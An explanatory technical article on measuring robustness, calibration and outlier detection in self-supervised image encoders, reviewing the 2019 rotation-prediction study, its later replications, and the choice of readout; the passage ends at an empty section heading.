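# Measuring robustness and uncertainty separately from clean accuracy in self-supervised learning

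## What clean accuracy, robustness and uncertainty each measure

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. It often has two parts. The encoder, a large neural network, turns the image into a vector of numbers called features, and a much smaller part predicts the label from those features. Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains the encoder without human labels, using a task whose answers come from the images themselves. According to *Pretext Matters* (2026), a study of medical imaging, SSL is now the dominant way to train general-purpose encoders on large unlabelled image collections.

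Researchers usually compare these encoders by clean accuracy alone, the share of ordinary test pictures that the finished classifier labels correctly. Robustness and uncertainty also matter once anyone relies on the classifier. Robustness is how well its accuracy holds up when the pictures change. Uncertainty concerns whether the classifier's probabilities indicate when it is likely to be wrong, though the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

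### Three ways to train without labels

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) describes rotation prediction, in which a network is trained to identify whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Gidaris and colleagues reasoned that a network can hardly tell an upside-down dog from an upright one without locating the dog, telling its head from its feet and learning how dogs usually appear in photographs. People mostly hold cameras upright, so there is nearly always one right answer, although a picture of a ball is an exception. A program can make quarter turns by flipping and swapping rows and columns of pixels, which avoids the faint traces of resizing that a network could use as a shortcut.

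*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which trains a network to match crops of the same image. SimCLR takes two random crops of every image in a batch, resizes them, distorts their colours and blurs them. The network is trained to produce similar vectors for two crops of the same image and dissimilar vectors for crops of different images. In a batch of 4,096 images, each crop has one correct match and 8,190 incorrect ones. The colour distortion matters because crops of the same image tend to have similar colours, so the network could otherwise match them on colour alone.

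Later methods train without the wrong candidates, so a network can make two crops agree simply by giving every picture the same vector. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) explains how one influential method, DINO, avoids this. DINO trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to produce the same output from a small piece of a scene as the teacher does from most of it. To keep the teacher from giving every picture the same output, DINO subtracts a running mean from the teacher's output and sharpens the result.

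Masked training hides part of an image and trains a network to predict the missing part. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cuts each image into 196 square patches and removes about three quarters of them at random. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a small second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels from the encoder's output. The method removes so many patches because neighbouring patches resemble each other. With only a few gaps, a network could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures, without learning much about objects.

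*Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka et al., 2026) sorts modern methods into contrastive methods such as SimCLR, non-contrastive methods such as those related to DINO, and masked methods. Rotation prediction is older than most of these.

Each exercise gives some reason to expect a particular kind of robustness. Crop matching rewards features that stay the same when colours shift or edges blur, so the resulting classifier may cope with bad lighting or a poor lens. But it can also remove information the eventual task needs, such as colour when the task is to tell ripe fruit from unripe. An evaluator can't tell from the exercise which effect will be larger.

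### The encoder and the readout

After training, engineers discard the parts of the model used only for the training task. Chen and colleagues drop the small network whose outputs they used to compare crops, and He and colleagues drop the decoder. The remaining encoder turns images into features but has no list of classes. Making it a classifier requires adding a readout, and this step uses human labels.

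The most common readout is a linear probe. The engineer freezes the encoder, runs labelled pictures through it, and trains a classifier that scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A nearest-neighbour readout needs no further training and assigns a new picture the most common class among the labelled pictures with the most similar features. In full fine-tuning, the engineer continues to train the encoder, along with the new classifier, on the labelled pictures.

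An encoder on its own has neither an accuracy nor a level of confidence, so every measurement below is of an encoder together with a readout. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of encoders for satellite images, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) therefore attach the same kind of probe to every encoder and train the probes under one protocol. They accept that any single score depends partly on the probe, and base their claims on the differences between encoders.

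### Inputs and outputs that an evaluator can test

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) uses a toy classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. This example illustrates the basic terms well.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of correct labels on unaltered test pictures from the same source as the labelled training pictures | 80 right labels on 100 new photographs from the same zoo |
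| Shifted data | Pictures of the same classes under changed conditions | An ape in fog, or an ape of a breed absent from training |
| Adversarial perturbation | A small change to the pixels, computed to make a classifier fail | An ape photograph with faint added noise that turns the label to "bear" |
| Outlier | A picture of none of the classes on the list | A meerkat, or a house number |
| Confidence | The highest probability that the classifier gives to any class | "Ape, 0.9" |
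| Calibration | Agreement between confidence and accuracy | 80 right labels among 100 pictures with confidence 0.8 |

Shifted data still has a correct label among the classes a classifier knows, while an outlier does not. A good classifier should label a foggy picture of an ape as an ape, but the best it can do with a meerkat, which belongs to none of its classes, is decline to label it. Some cases are harder to sort. A satellite picture under thin cloud is shifted data, but if the cloud is so thick that nobody could name the land beneath it, the label can't be recovered. Papers add to the confusion by using the abbreviation OOD (out-of-distribution) for both. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025), which compares image classifiers on nine qualities, uses "OOD robustness" to mean accuracy on pictures from other domains, such as sketches. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha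 et al., 2026) uses "OOD detection" to mean rejecting pictures that lie outside the known classes.

An attacker typically creates an adversarial perturbation by using the network's own responses to search for the small change that does the most damage, whereas fog or a new camera alters images without regard to the classifier's weak points. Tests on ordinary shifts therefore measure how well a classifier performs under conditions that someone collected or simulated, while adversarial tests estimate its worst-case performance within a small distance of the original image. Hesse and colleagues treat robustness to adversarial attacks, to image corruptions such as JPEG compression, and to changes of domain as three separate kinds.

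"Robustness" usually refers to whether accuracy survives a distribution shift, as it does for Hesse and colleagues. Lehmann and colleagues also use it for whether calibration and the other uncertainty properties survive. A reader who sees an encoder called robust should check which of these its makers tested.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the rest

Clean accuracy is the fraction of images in a single set for which the classifier's top label matches the true label. It doesn't measure robustness or uncertainty.

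Clean accuracy does not measure how a classifier performs on pictures unlike those in its test set. One classifier might recognise apes by the texture of their fur and another by the outline of their bodies. On sharp, well-lit zoo photographs both cues work, and the two classifiers could agree on every picture. They begin to disagree in fog or blur, which hides fur texture long before it hides an outline. More test pictures from the same zoo would give a more precise estimate of clean accuracy but would not reveal that the classifiers rely on different cues. Hesse and colleagues test for this difference directly with composite pictures, such as a cat's shape filled in with elephant skin.

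Clean accuracy also ignores the probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels. Suppose two classifiers give identical labels to the same 100 photographs, and 80 of the labels are right. Classifier A assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every label, while classifier B assigns 0.99 to each correct label and 0.95 to each wrong one. A is perfectly calibrated on these photographs, but its confidence is useless for finding the 20 mistakes because it is the same for every label. B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 0.98 against an accuracy of 0.80, but rechecking its 20 least confident labels would catch every mistake.

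Calibration and the ranking of errors are separate from accuracy and from each other, as Jaeger and colleagues argue in general terms. Lehmann and colleagues give the limiting case, in which a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of each class can be calibrated.

Accuracy puts some constraints on the other quantities, but they can't be calculated from it. A classifier that is always right has no mistakes to rank, and if it is calibrated, its confidence must always be 1. In practice, a better encoder may also improve several qualities at once, so evaluators have good reason to allow for accuracy when comparing models.

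### Three meanings of "uncertainty"

**Calibrated probabilities.** In this sense, a classifier handles uncertainty well if its stated probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network can't confidently tell whether the road is clear. To weigh the sensors against each other, the car needs probabilities on a common scale. If the network reported 0.99 confidence but was right only 80% of the time, the car would give the camera too much weight.

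A model ranks its own errors well if it gives wrong labels lower confidence than right ones, whatever the confidence values are. Guo and colleagues mention a medical system that hands a case to a doctor when its confidence in a diagnosis is low, and they present this as another reason to want calibration. Jaeger and colleagues' argument suggests that a good ranking is enough. If a hospital has enough doctors to review 20% of cases, it can use held-out cases to find the score below which 20% of them fall, then refer new cases that score below it. This works with any score that ranks errors lowest, but the cut-off carries over only as long as new patients resemble the held-out ones. Calibration becomes useful if the doctor reads the number, or if the hospital wants a rule such as "refer anything with more than a 10% risk of error".

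Researchers study this ability under several names, including failure prediction, misclassification detection and selective prediction, in which a model abstains on the inputs it is least confident about.

**Noticing outliers.** Outlier detection means telling pictures of the known classes from pictures of anything else. Ordinary confidence, the highest class probability, is limited here because the probabilities must add up to one over the known classes. A classifier that chooses between ape and bear therefore has a confidence of at least 0.5, even for a picture of a house number. Confidence can still work if it tends to be lower for outliers than for apes and bears, and evaluators may also use scores computed from other parts of the network.

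Outlier detection is easy to confuse with error detection, but the two can require opposite responses to the same picture. If a classifier labels a photograph of an ape "bear", an outlier detector should accept the picture because ape is one of the classifier's classes, while an error detector should flag it. Jaeger and colleagues criticize much outlier research because its stated aim is to catch a classifier's failures, yet its tests reward detectors for accepting familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) adds another difference, which is that an outlier detection score partly reflects the evaluator's choice of outliers, since a meerkat poses a different problem from a house number.

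A joint score seems right for choosing which finished system to install, but it is less help in finding out what a change in training did, because a gain in one component can hide a loss in another. Li and colleagues argue that a system in use encounters both familiar images and outliers, so scoring outlier detection and error detection separately can mislead about which classifier is more dependable. They propose a joint score for a system that first checks whether an image belongs to a known class and then whether to trust the label. Jaeger and colleagues also prefer a score that takes accuracy into account, because a model can look better at detecting its errors simply by making more errors that are easy to detect. Reporting the components for the same model, accuracy included, addresses most of these concerns.

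### Who needs the separate measurements

One group is people choosing between released encoders. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of self-supervised encoders that others can use as released, with frozen weights. People who use such an encoder didn't train it and typically see it ranked by clean accuracy. Someone mapping land use from satellites will get haze and cloud, and should care how accuracy and confidence hold up under both. A clinic that sends doubtful scans to a radiologist depends on how well the model's confidence ranks its errors below its correct predictions. Adversarial robustness may matter a great deal to a company filtering images that people are trying to sneak past it, but hardly at all to a biologist sorting pictures from a wildlife camera. Hesse and colleagues reach a similar view, and their overall score lets users choose how much weight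 each quality gets.

The other group is people who claim that a training method makes models safer to use. Siméoni and colleagues list robustness to shifts in the input among the desirable properties of self-supervised models, and *Pretext Matters* makes a similar general statement in its introduction. Such statements may hold for many encoders and many shifts, but they don't specify which changes to the input they cover, what the models are compared with, or whether the probabilities stay reliable as well as the labels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, proposed also judging self-supervised methods on robustness and uncertainty, arguing that clean accuracy alone can hide the benefits. It can also hide harms. If a method left clean accuracy unchanged but made a classifier more confident in its mistakes,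 the usual test would not detect the harm to people who rely on that confidence.

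## The 2019 rotation experiment and attempts to repeat it

In 2019, classifiers built on self-supervised features were still less accurate than fully supervised ones, and adding a self-supervised task to supervised training did little for clean accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether the added task had benefits that clean accuracy doesn't measure. For most of their tests, they compared a network trained jointly on class labels and rotation prediction with one trained on labels alone. Evaluators now often freeze an encoder and attach a probe instead.

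### Adding rotation prediction to a classifier

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The main network is a 40-2 Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with 40 layers and twice the usual number of channels. Its final features feed two output layers, or heads. One head predicts the class and the other predicts which way up the image is. For an image $x$ with label $y$, training minimises

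$$L(x,y) = L_{\text{class}}(x,y) + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r \in \{0,90,180,270\}} L_{\text{rot}}(R_r(x), r)$$

where $R_r(x)$ is the image after a turn of $r$ degrees. Both losses are cross-entropies: minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the right answer. The rotation head learns from all four orientations of every image, while the class head learns only from the upright one.

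The class head never has to label a rotated image, and this matters. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a network without the rotation head, adding rotated images to the training data under their usual class labels. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 63.7%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary training. Any benefit of the rotation task therefore doesn't come from merely showing the network rotated images.

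Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that stripes may be enough to label a zebra but not to tell which way up it is, so the rotation task should push the network towards using shape and make it more robust. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the rotation-trained networks relied more on shape. Two of the three conference reviewers asked why the method should work. The area chair recommended accepting the paper for its empirical results, while acknowledging the lack of theory.

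### Corrupted and attacked images

The corruption test used CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images altered by nineteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The label-only network classified 94.7% of clean images correctly and, on average, 72.3% of corrupted ones. Adding rotation prediction raised these figures to 95.5% and 76.9%. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points for Gaussian noise and 11.4 for glass blur but only 4.2 for frost, and it fell slightly for JPEG compression.

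An attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 94.8% to zero, so the adversarial test needs a different baseline. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by an attack. With this defence alone, accuracy was 84.2% on clean images and 44.8% under attack. Adding rotation prediction lowered clean accuracy to 83.5% and raised accuracy under attack to 50.4%.

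Several checks support the adversarial result. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 left the figures unchanged, and an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients did no more damage than the standard one. The advantage also grew as the permitted pixel change got larger. But the gain depends on which defence rotation prediction is combined with, and it was only 1.2 points with TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training.

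### Wrong training labels

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested robustness to errors in the training labels, which is separate from robustness to changed inputs. They replaced a fraction $s$ of the labels with random classes, trained on the result, and tested on correctly labeled images. They averaged the test error over eleven values of $s$ from 0 to 1. Rotation prediction lowered this average from 27.4% to 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.6% to 47.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 gain as a 26% relative improvement, which is the 5.6-point drop divided by the lower error. Dividing by the baseline error, as is more usual, gives 20%.

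Rotation prediction also improved gold loss correction, a method for training on mislabeled data that uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often each class has been swapped for another. With 5% trusted labels, gold loss correction alone had an average CIFAR-10 error of 14.6%, and adding rotation prediction reduced it to 10.5%. Without rotation prediction, doubling the trusted labels to 10% reduced the error only to 11.6%.

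The training schedule makes these gains harder to interpret. The rotation networks trained on rotation alone for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then on rotation and labels together for 40. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a longer second phase led the network to fit the wrong labels. Some of the benefit may come from stopping early, but they do not describe a label-only network trained on an equally short schedule, which would show how much.

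### Outliers

To test outlier detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and then mixed its test images with eight kinds of outlier, including random noise, textures, house numbers, scenes and CIFAR-100 objects. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a random CIFAR-10 image, which is 50% by chance. Over five runs, the baseline, which uses the classifier's confidence, averaged 91.4% and their method averaged 96.2%.

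The method changes the anomaly score as well as the training. The score combines how far the class probabilities are from uniform with how badly the rotation head does on four rotated copies of the image. A network trained to orient cars and frogs should be worse at orienting a texture. The printed formula adds the two parts, but the first is larger for confident predictions, which are more typical of ordinary images, so one of the signs presumably needs to be flipped.

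The gains also varied widely across outlier datasets. AUROC rose from 87.9% to 97.4% for textures and from 91.9% to 98.9% for house numbers. For CIFAR-100 objects, the outliers most like the training data, it rose from 87.2% to 90.9%. At a threshold that catches 95% of those objects, the share of ordinary images flagged by mistake fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%.

Two more experiments used no class labels. In each, a network trained on images from a single class had to recognise images from the other classes as outliers. The self-supervised network learned to predict rotations and small horizontal and vertical shifts. The comparison network, which Hendrycks and colleagues call fully supervised, learned to separate the one class from a large collection of other images. On CIFAR-10 the self-supervised network averaged 90.1% against the comparison network's 87.3%. It scored higher on eight of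 the ten classes but lower on airplanes, with 77.5% against 87.6%.

On 30 classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap was far wider, at 85.7% against 56.1%. However, rotation prediction alone reached 65.3%. The rest of the gain came from predicting shifts, predicting whether the image had been resized, and adding a self-attention module, which helps the network compare distant parts of an image. The module changes the architecture, and Hendrycks and colleagues list it only for the self-supervised networks. The 9-point gap between 65.3% and 56.1% is probably a better estimate of what rotation prediction did by itself.

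### Clean accuracy did not stay constant

Clean accuracy changed in every test for which Hendrycks and colleagues report it, although they write that it "stays constant" and therefore masks the gains in robustness and uncertainty estimation.

| 2019 test | Change in clean accuracy from adding rotation | Change in the target score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, CIFAR-10 | +0.8 points | +4.6 points of accuracy |
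| Attacked images, CIFAR-10 | −0.7 | +5.6 points of accuracy |
| Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | −1.3 (with all labels correct) | 5.6 points less average error |
| Wrong labels, CIFAR-100 | −2.3 (with all labels correct) | 5.2 points less average error |
| Outliers, CIFAR-10 | None reported | +4.8 points of AUROC |

"Constant" is fair as a loose summary of clean accuracy, since each change in it is smaller than the gain reported with it. The word is less fair for the corruption test, where clean accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.5%. That rise removes about 15% of the clean errors and may explain some of the improvement on corrupted images.

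The clean gain on CIFAR-10 is probably real. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) added a similar rotation loss to a larger network, and clean accuracy rose from 95.87% to 96.54%, with a standard deviation below 0.1 across three runs. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 outlier detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found a smaller rise, from 95.06% to 95.35%, which is within their run-to-run variation.

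In the label-noise test, rotation prediction hurt performance in some settings because of the training schedule. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 40 epochs for the second phase based on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, then used the same number for CIFAR-100. They report that longer training closes the CIFAR-100 gap but somewhat reduces protection against wrong labels. Rotation prediction helped in every setting with more than 20% of the labels corrupted. An engineer who expects very few wrong labels would probably do better without it, at least on that schedule.

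### Measuring calibration

Hendrycks and colleagues put "uncertainty" in their title, but they tested only outlier detection. One conference reviewer objected that uncertainty and outlier detection are related but not identical. The researchers did not measure calibration, so their results can't show whether rotation prediction makes a classifier's probabilities more trustworthy.

Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained classifiers on labels plus one self-supervised task. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds and reported accuracy, log loss and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tasks included rotation prediction and a jigsaw task, in which an image is cut into nine tiles and the network identifies which of 30 ways they were shuffled.

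They tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10, and on corrupted versions of both. They also used CIFAR-10.1, about 2,000 new photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Test data | Training | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Clean ECE | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, corrupted | Labels only | 98.87 | 77.64 | 0.011 | 0.176 |
| | With rotation | 98.83 | 69.28 | 0.012 | 0.209 |
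| | With jigsaw | 98.86 | 71.36 | 0.011 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Labels only | 86.85 | 66.22 | 0.112 | 0.286 |
| | With rotation | 89.33 | 64.40 | 0.082 | 0.273 |
| | With jigsaw | 90.12 | 71.02 | 0.085 | 0.241 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Labels only | 86.85 | 76.05 | 0.112 | 0.199 |
| | With rotation | 89.33 | 78.92 | 0.082 | 0.158 |
| | With jigsaw | 90.12 | 80.97 | 0.085 | 0.163 |

The MNIST result is the strongest evidence here for measuring robustness separately, and it is the opposite of the 2019 paper's result. Clean accuracy and clean calibration were almost identical with and without rotation prediction, but on corrupted digits the rotation network lost 8.4 points of accuracy and was worse calibrated. Comparing the two networks' clean accuracy would not have revealed this.

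Digits are also poorly suited to the rotation task. A 0 looks much the same upside down, and an upside-down 6 looks close to a 9, so the correct orientation is often ambiguous. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci themselves point to the lack of background in MNIST images. No experiment tested either explanation, and the jigsaw task did nearly as much harm.

On CIFAR-10, rotation prediction raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered corrupted accuracy by 1.8. Corrupted ECE still improved slightly, and log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, fell from 3.42 to 2.62. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci worry that better calibration might just be a side effect of better accuracy. That could explain much of the jigsaw result, where accuracy and calibration improved together, but not the rotation result on corrupted CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell.

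Their written conclusions are more favorable to self-supervision than their results. They write that almost all the tasks help on CIFAR-10 and that accuracy on the corrupted images improves by more than 5 points. But the jigsaw task gained only 4.8 points, and rotation prediction lost accuracy. A fourth task, predicting the position of one patch relative to another, lowered clean accuracy to 72.17% and did badly on everything else.

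Even the better networks were poorly calibrated after a shift. An ECE of 0.24 means that confidence differed from accuracy by 24 percentage points on average. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci also found that the networks' predictions often stayed close to certain on shifted images, and concluded that none of the methods gives reliable uncertainty estimates.

### The added loss in adversarial training

Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, revisited the attack test on CIFAR-10 with a different network, ResNet-18. They separated two decisions that Hendrycks and colleagues had mostly made together: whether the rotation head learns from attacked or unaltered images, and whether the attack used in training targets only the class head or both heads. At test time the attack always targets only the class head.

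| Use of rotation in adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 8/255 | Under attack, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.46 | 44.69 | 34.60 |
| Rotation loss on unaltered images | 86.59 | 44.51 | 33.89 |
| Rotation loss on attacked images, attack targets the class head | 86.24 | 45.77 | 35.54 |
| Rotation loss on attacked images, attack targets both heads | 84.61 | 48.11 | 38.76 |

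The last row is closest to the 2019 method. There, the added loss raised accuracy under attack by 3.4 points, compared with the 5.6 points Hendrycks and colleagues found, and clean accuracy fell by a little under a point.

The two studies disagree about what caused the improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues found that attacking the rotation head during training was optional, and credited the rotation loss itself. In Kucer and colleagues' runs, the rotation loss added only about 1 point when the attack targeted only the class head, and most of the improvement appeared when it targeted both heads. They suggest that an attack on two objectives works like an ensemble of attacks, so the network learns to resist a wider range of changes.

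When the rotation head learned from unaltered images, the network became slightly more accurate on clean images and under weak attacks, but less accurate under attacks stronger than those it had trained on. The effect was larger in a variant that limits the total size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. In that variant, accuracy under an attack twice the training strength fell from 34.05% to 28.80%.

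Kucer and colleagues also tested these variants on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking changed. A network trained without rotation against attacks limited in total size averaged 78.36% across the corruptions. Adding the rotation loss on unaltered images raised this to 80.23%, but the version with the best accuracy under attack averaged 76.52%. The choice of variant therefore depends on whether robustness to attacks or to corruptions matters more.

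Kucer and colleagues also tested pre-training. They first trained a network to predict rotations on attacked images, then used its weights as the starting point for adversarial training on labels. One version of this raised accuracy under attack from 44.01% to 45.91%, and the other lowered it to 43.70%. When the second stage also included the rotation loss, the pre-trained networks reached 47.37% and 47.16%, slightly below the 48.11% reached without pre-training. The abstract reports no benefit "if self-supervision is incorporated into adversarial training", which is easy to misread as saying that the rotation loss failed. The results make clear that the sentence means pre-training brings no further benefit once that loss is included.

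Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because two baselines in the study that apparently follow the same recipe score 44.69% and 44.01% under attack. The 3.4-point gain from the rotation loss is well above that 0.68-point gap, and the 1.9-point gain from pre-training is less clearly above it. Replacing rotation with a jigsaw task gave 47.57%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on rotation in particular.

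### Outlier detection without the rotation head

The 2019 outlier result has two possible explanations. Training on rotation might have made the classifier less confident on outliers, or the rotation head might have supplied a useful second signal at test time. The baseline had no rotation head, so the comparison can't separate these effects. The reviewer who objected to the title asked how well the classifier's highest probability alone would detect outliers.

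Ahmed and Courville found that training with rotation prediction made the classifier's own confidence more useful for detecting outliers, at least on CIFAR-10. They used rotation prediction only in training and scored outliers with the class head. They trained on nine classes at a time and treated the tenth as outliers. Their metric was average precision, which summarises what share of the flagged images are true outliers as the threshold varies. A random detector would get about 10%. Rotation prediction raised the mean score from 34.92% to 40.22%.

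The gain was very uneven. Average precision rose from 38.06% to 53.12% when cats were the outliers, but only from 28.35% to 29.36% for ships. On five small subsets of ImageNet, each made up of similar things such as spiders or dogs, the gains were between 0.1 and 1.7 points, mostly within or near the variation between runs. Ahmed and Courville also tried hiding a random square near the centre of each CIFAR-10 training image. This raised clean accuracy slightly but didn't improve outlier detection.

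Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct repeat of the 2019 detector. They trained it three times per dataset with ResNet-18, except on full ImageNet, where they report a single result from a larger network, ResNet-50. They separated outliers that resemble the known classes ("near") from those that don't ("far"). By their grouping, seven of the eight outlier types in the 2019 average would count as far, or are pure noise. On near outliers, the results were:

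- CIFAR-10: AUROC rose from 88.03% to 92.68%, close to the size of the 2019 gain.
- CIFAR-100: it fell from 80.27% to 76.43%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points.
- ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet: it fell from 83.34% to 81.59%, with clean accuracy the same to two decimals, at 86.37%.
- Full ImageNet: it rose from 76.02% to 76.52%.

The method did better on far outliers in the ImageNet sets, with gains of 2.4 and 4.8 points. The CIFAR-10 result held up, but the benefit for near outliers mostly disappeared on datasets with more classes. ImageNet-200 is also a clear example of the problem that Hendrycks and colleagues described, although here identical clean accuracy accompanied a loss rather than a gain.

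Abrahao (2026) reran rotation prediction with the OpenOOD code in *GEODE*, a paper on a newer detection method. With the highest class probability as the score, rotation prediction raised near-outlier AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.03% to 92.54% but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-100, from 80.27% to 79.42%. The label-only figures match Zhang and colleagues' to two decimals, so the two studies probably share a baseline and are not fully independent. The gain on CIFAR-10 also depended on the score. With a nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, rotation prediction made CIFAR-10 detection about 1 point worse.

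### What differs between the studies

The results conflict most clearly on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where rotation prediction raised accuracy by 4.6 points in 2019 and lowered it by 1.8 points in 2022. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci did not rerun the 2019 training recipe, and several of their choices could have affected the result.

One difference is the task itself. Hendrycks and colleagues used four angles in steps of 90 degrees, and Bui and Maifeld-Carucci used eight in steps of 45 degrees. Rotating an image by 45 degrees requires computing new pixel values and filling empty corners, which may bring back the kind of shortcut that 90-degree rotations avoid.

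The weight on the rotation loss also differs, at 0.5 in the 2019 corruption test and 0.1 in the 2022 benchmark. Ahmed and Courville tuned theirs for clean accuracy and also chose 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A lower weight would normally make the effect smaller in either direction, so it doesn't easily explain a drop in performance.

The baselines also differ widely. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci's label-only network reached 86.85% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 94.7% for the smaller network in the 2019 study. Their published settings don't include random cropping or mirroring of the training images, which Hendrycks and colleagues used, and this may explain much of the gap. The 2.5-point gain in clean accuracy may be partly due to the weak baseline, which leaves more room for any extra task to help. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci's result is good evidence that rotation prediction can hurt, but weaker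 evidence of its effect on a well-trained classifier.

In the attack test, the studies differ mainly in how they apply the rotation loss. Hendrycks and colleagues pass all four orientations of each image through the network, while Kucer and colleagues pick one at random. Kucer and colleagues also average the rotation loss over the batch when generating attacks and choose their final network by clean accuracy on held-out images. Any of these differences, or the change of network, could have shrunk the gain from 5.6 points to 3.4.

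A small experiment that none of these studies ran could separate most of these explanations for the corruption result. It would train the 2019 network with four angles and with eight, with and without cropping and mirroring, and at both loss weights, and measure accuracy and ECE on corrupted images each time. The eight configurations and two label-only baselines would use a dataset small enough for a single graphics card.

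## Choosing the readout and the models to compare

The rotation studies mostly trained one network on labels and rotations together, so each run produced a single classifier to test. An evaluator who starts from a released self-supervised encoder has to add a readout first, and the choice of readout can affect calibration and adversarial robustness as well as clean accuracy. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison of 326 image classifiers, self-supervised models had lower calibration error than supervised ones when only a linear probe was trained, but not after fine-tuning. Their resistance to adversarial attack changed in the opposite direction.

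### Nearest neighbours, linear probe and fine-tuning

*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) lists these as the three main readouts, in order of increasing complexity.

A nearest-neighbour readout classifies each test image by a vote among the labels of the $k$ most similar training images. It needs no training and always gives the same answer for the same labelled images and $k$. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) therefore suggests that it may be the most direct test of an encoder and the one that needs the least compute. It is less convenient for testing uncertainty because, with 20 equally weighted neighbours, confidence moves in steps of 0.05 and any class without a vote gets a probability of zero.

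A linear probe has a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, the probe's probability for class $c$ is

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot f(x) + b_j)}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy on the labelled images, often with a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ on the overall size of the weights. The probe can only use information that a weighted sum of the features can extract, so a low score may mean that the information is missing or that it is present in a form the probe cannot fully use.

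Full fine-tuning fixes only the architecture and the starting weights, so the result depends heavily on the training recipe. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared released encoders over more than 1,500 training runs. Its fine-tuning recipe ran for 100 epochs and gave each layer 0.75 times the learning rate of the layer above it, so the bottom of a 12-layer encoder learns at about 3% of the top rate. The recipe also blended training images and used label smoothing of 0.1, which sets the target probability for the correct class at about 0.9 instead of 1. The linear probes were trained without blending. These choices change how confident a classifier becomes, so a difference in calibration between a probed and a fine-tuned encoder may come from the recipe rather than the features.

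*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* mentions intermediate options such as support vector machines on frozen features, fine-tuning only some layers, and fine-tuning on 1% or 10% of the labels.

*Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) finds that studies of discriminative methods, such as SimCLR and DINO, mostly report linear probes, while studies of generative methods, such as masked autoencoders, mostly report fine-tuning. The *Cookbook* traces the return of fine-tuning to the masked autoencoder paper, where He and colleagues argued that linear-probe accuracy doesn't track accuracy after fine-tuning. Headline accuracies from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable.

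Readouts can disagree about whether even a small change to one method helped. Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, modified SimCLR's loss and tested it on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With a ResNet-18 encoder, 1-nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 17.29% to 18.84%, but linear-probe accuracy went from 30.76% to 30.66%. With a small vision transformer, both rose by more than 3 points. The paper gives no error bars for this dataset, so the 0.1-point drop means little, but someone who ran only the probe on ResNet-18 would have concluded that the new loss made no difference.

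### Regularisation and random seeds

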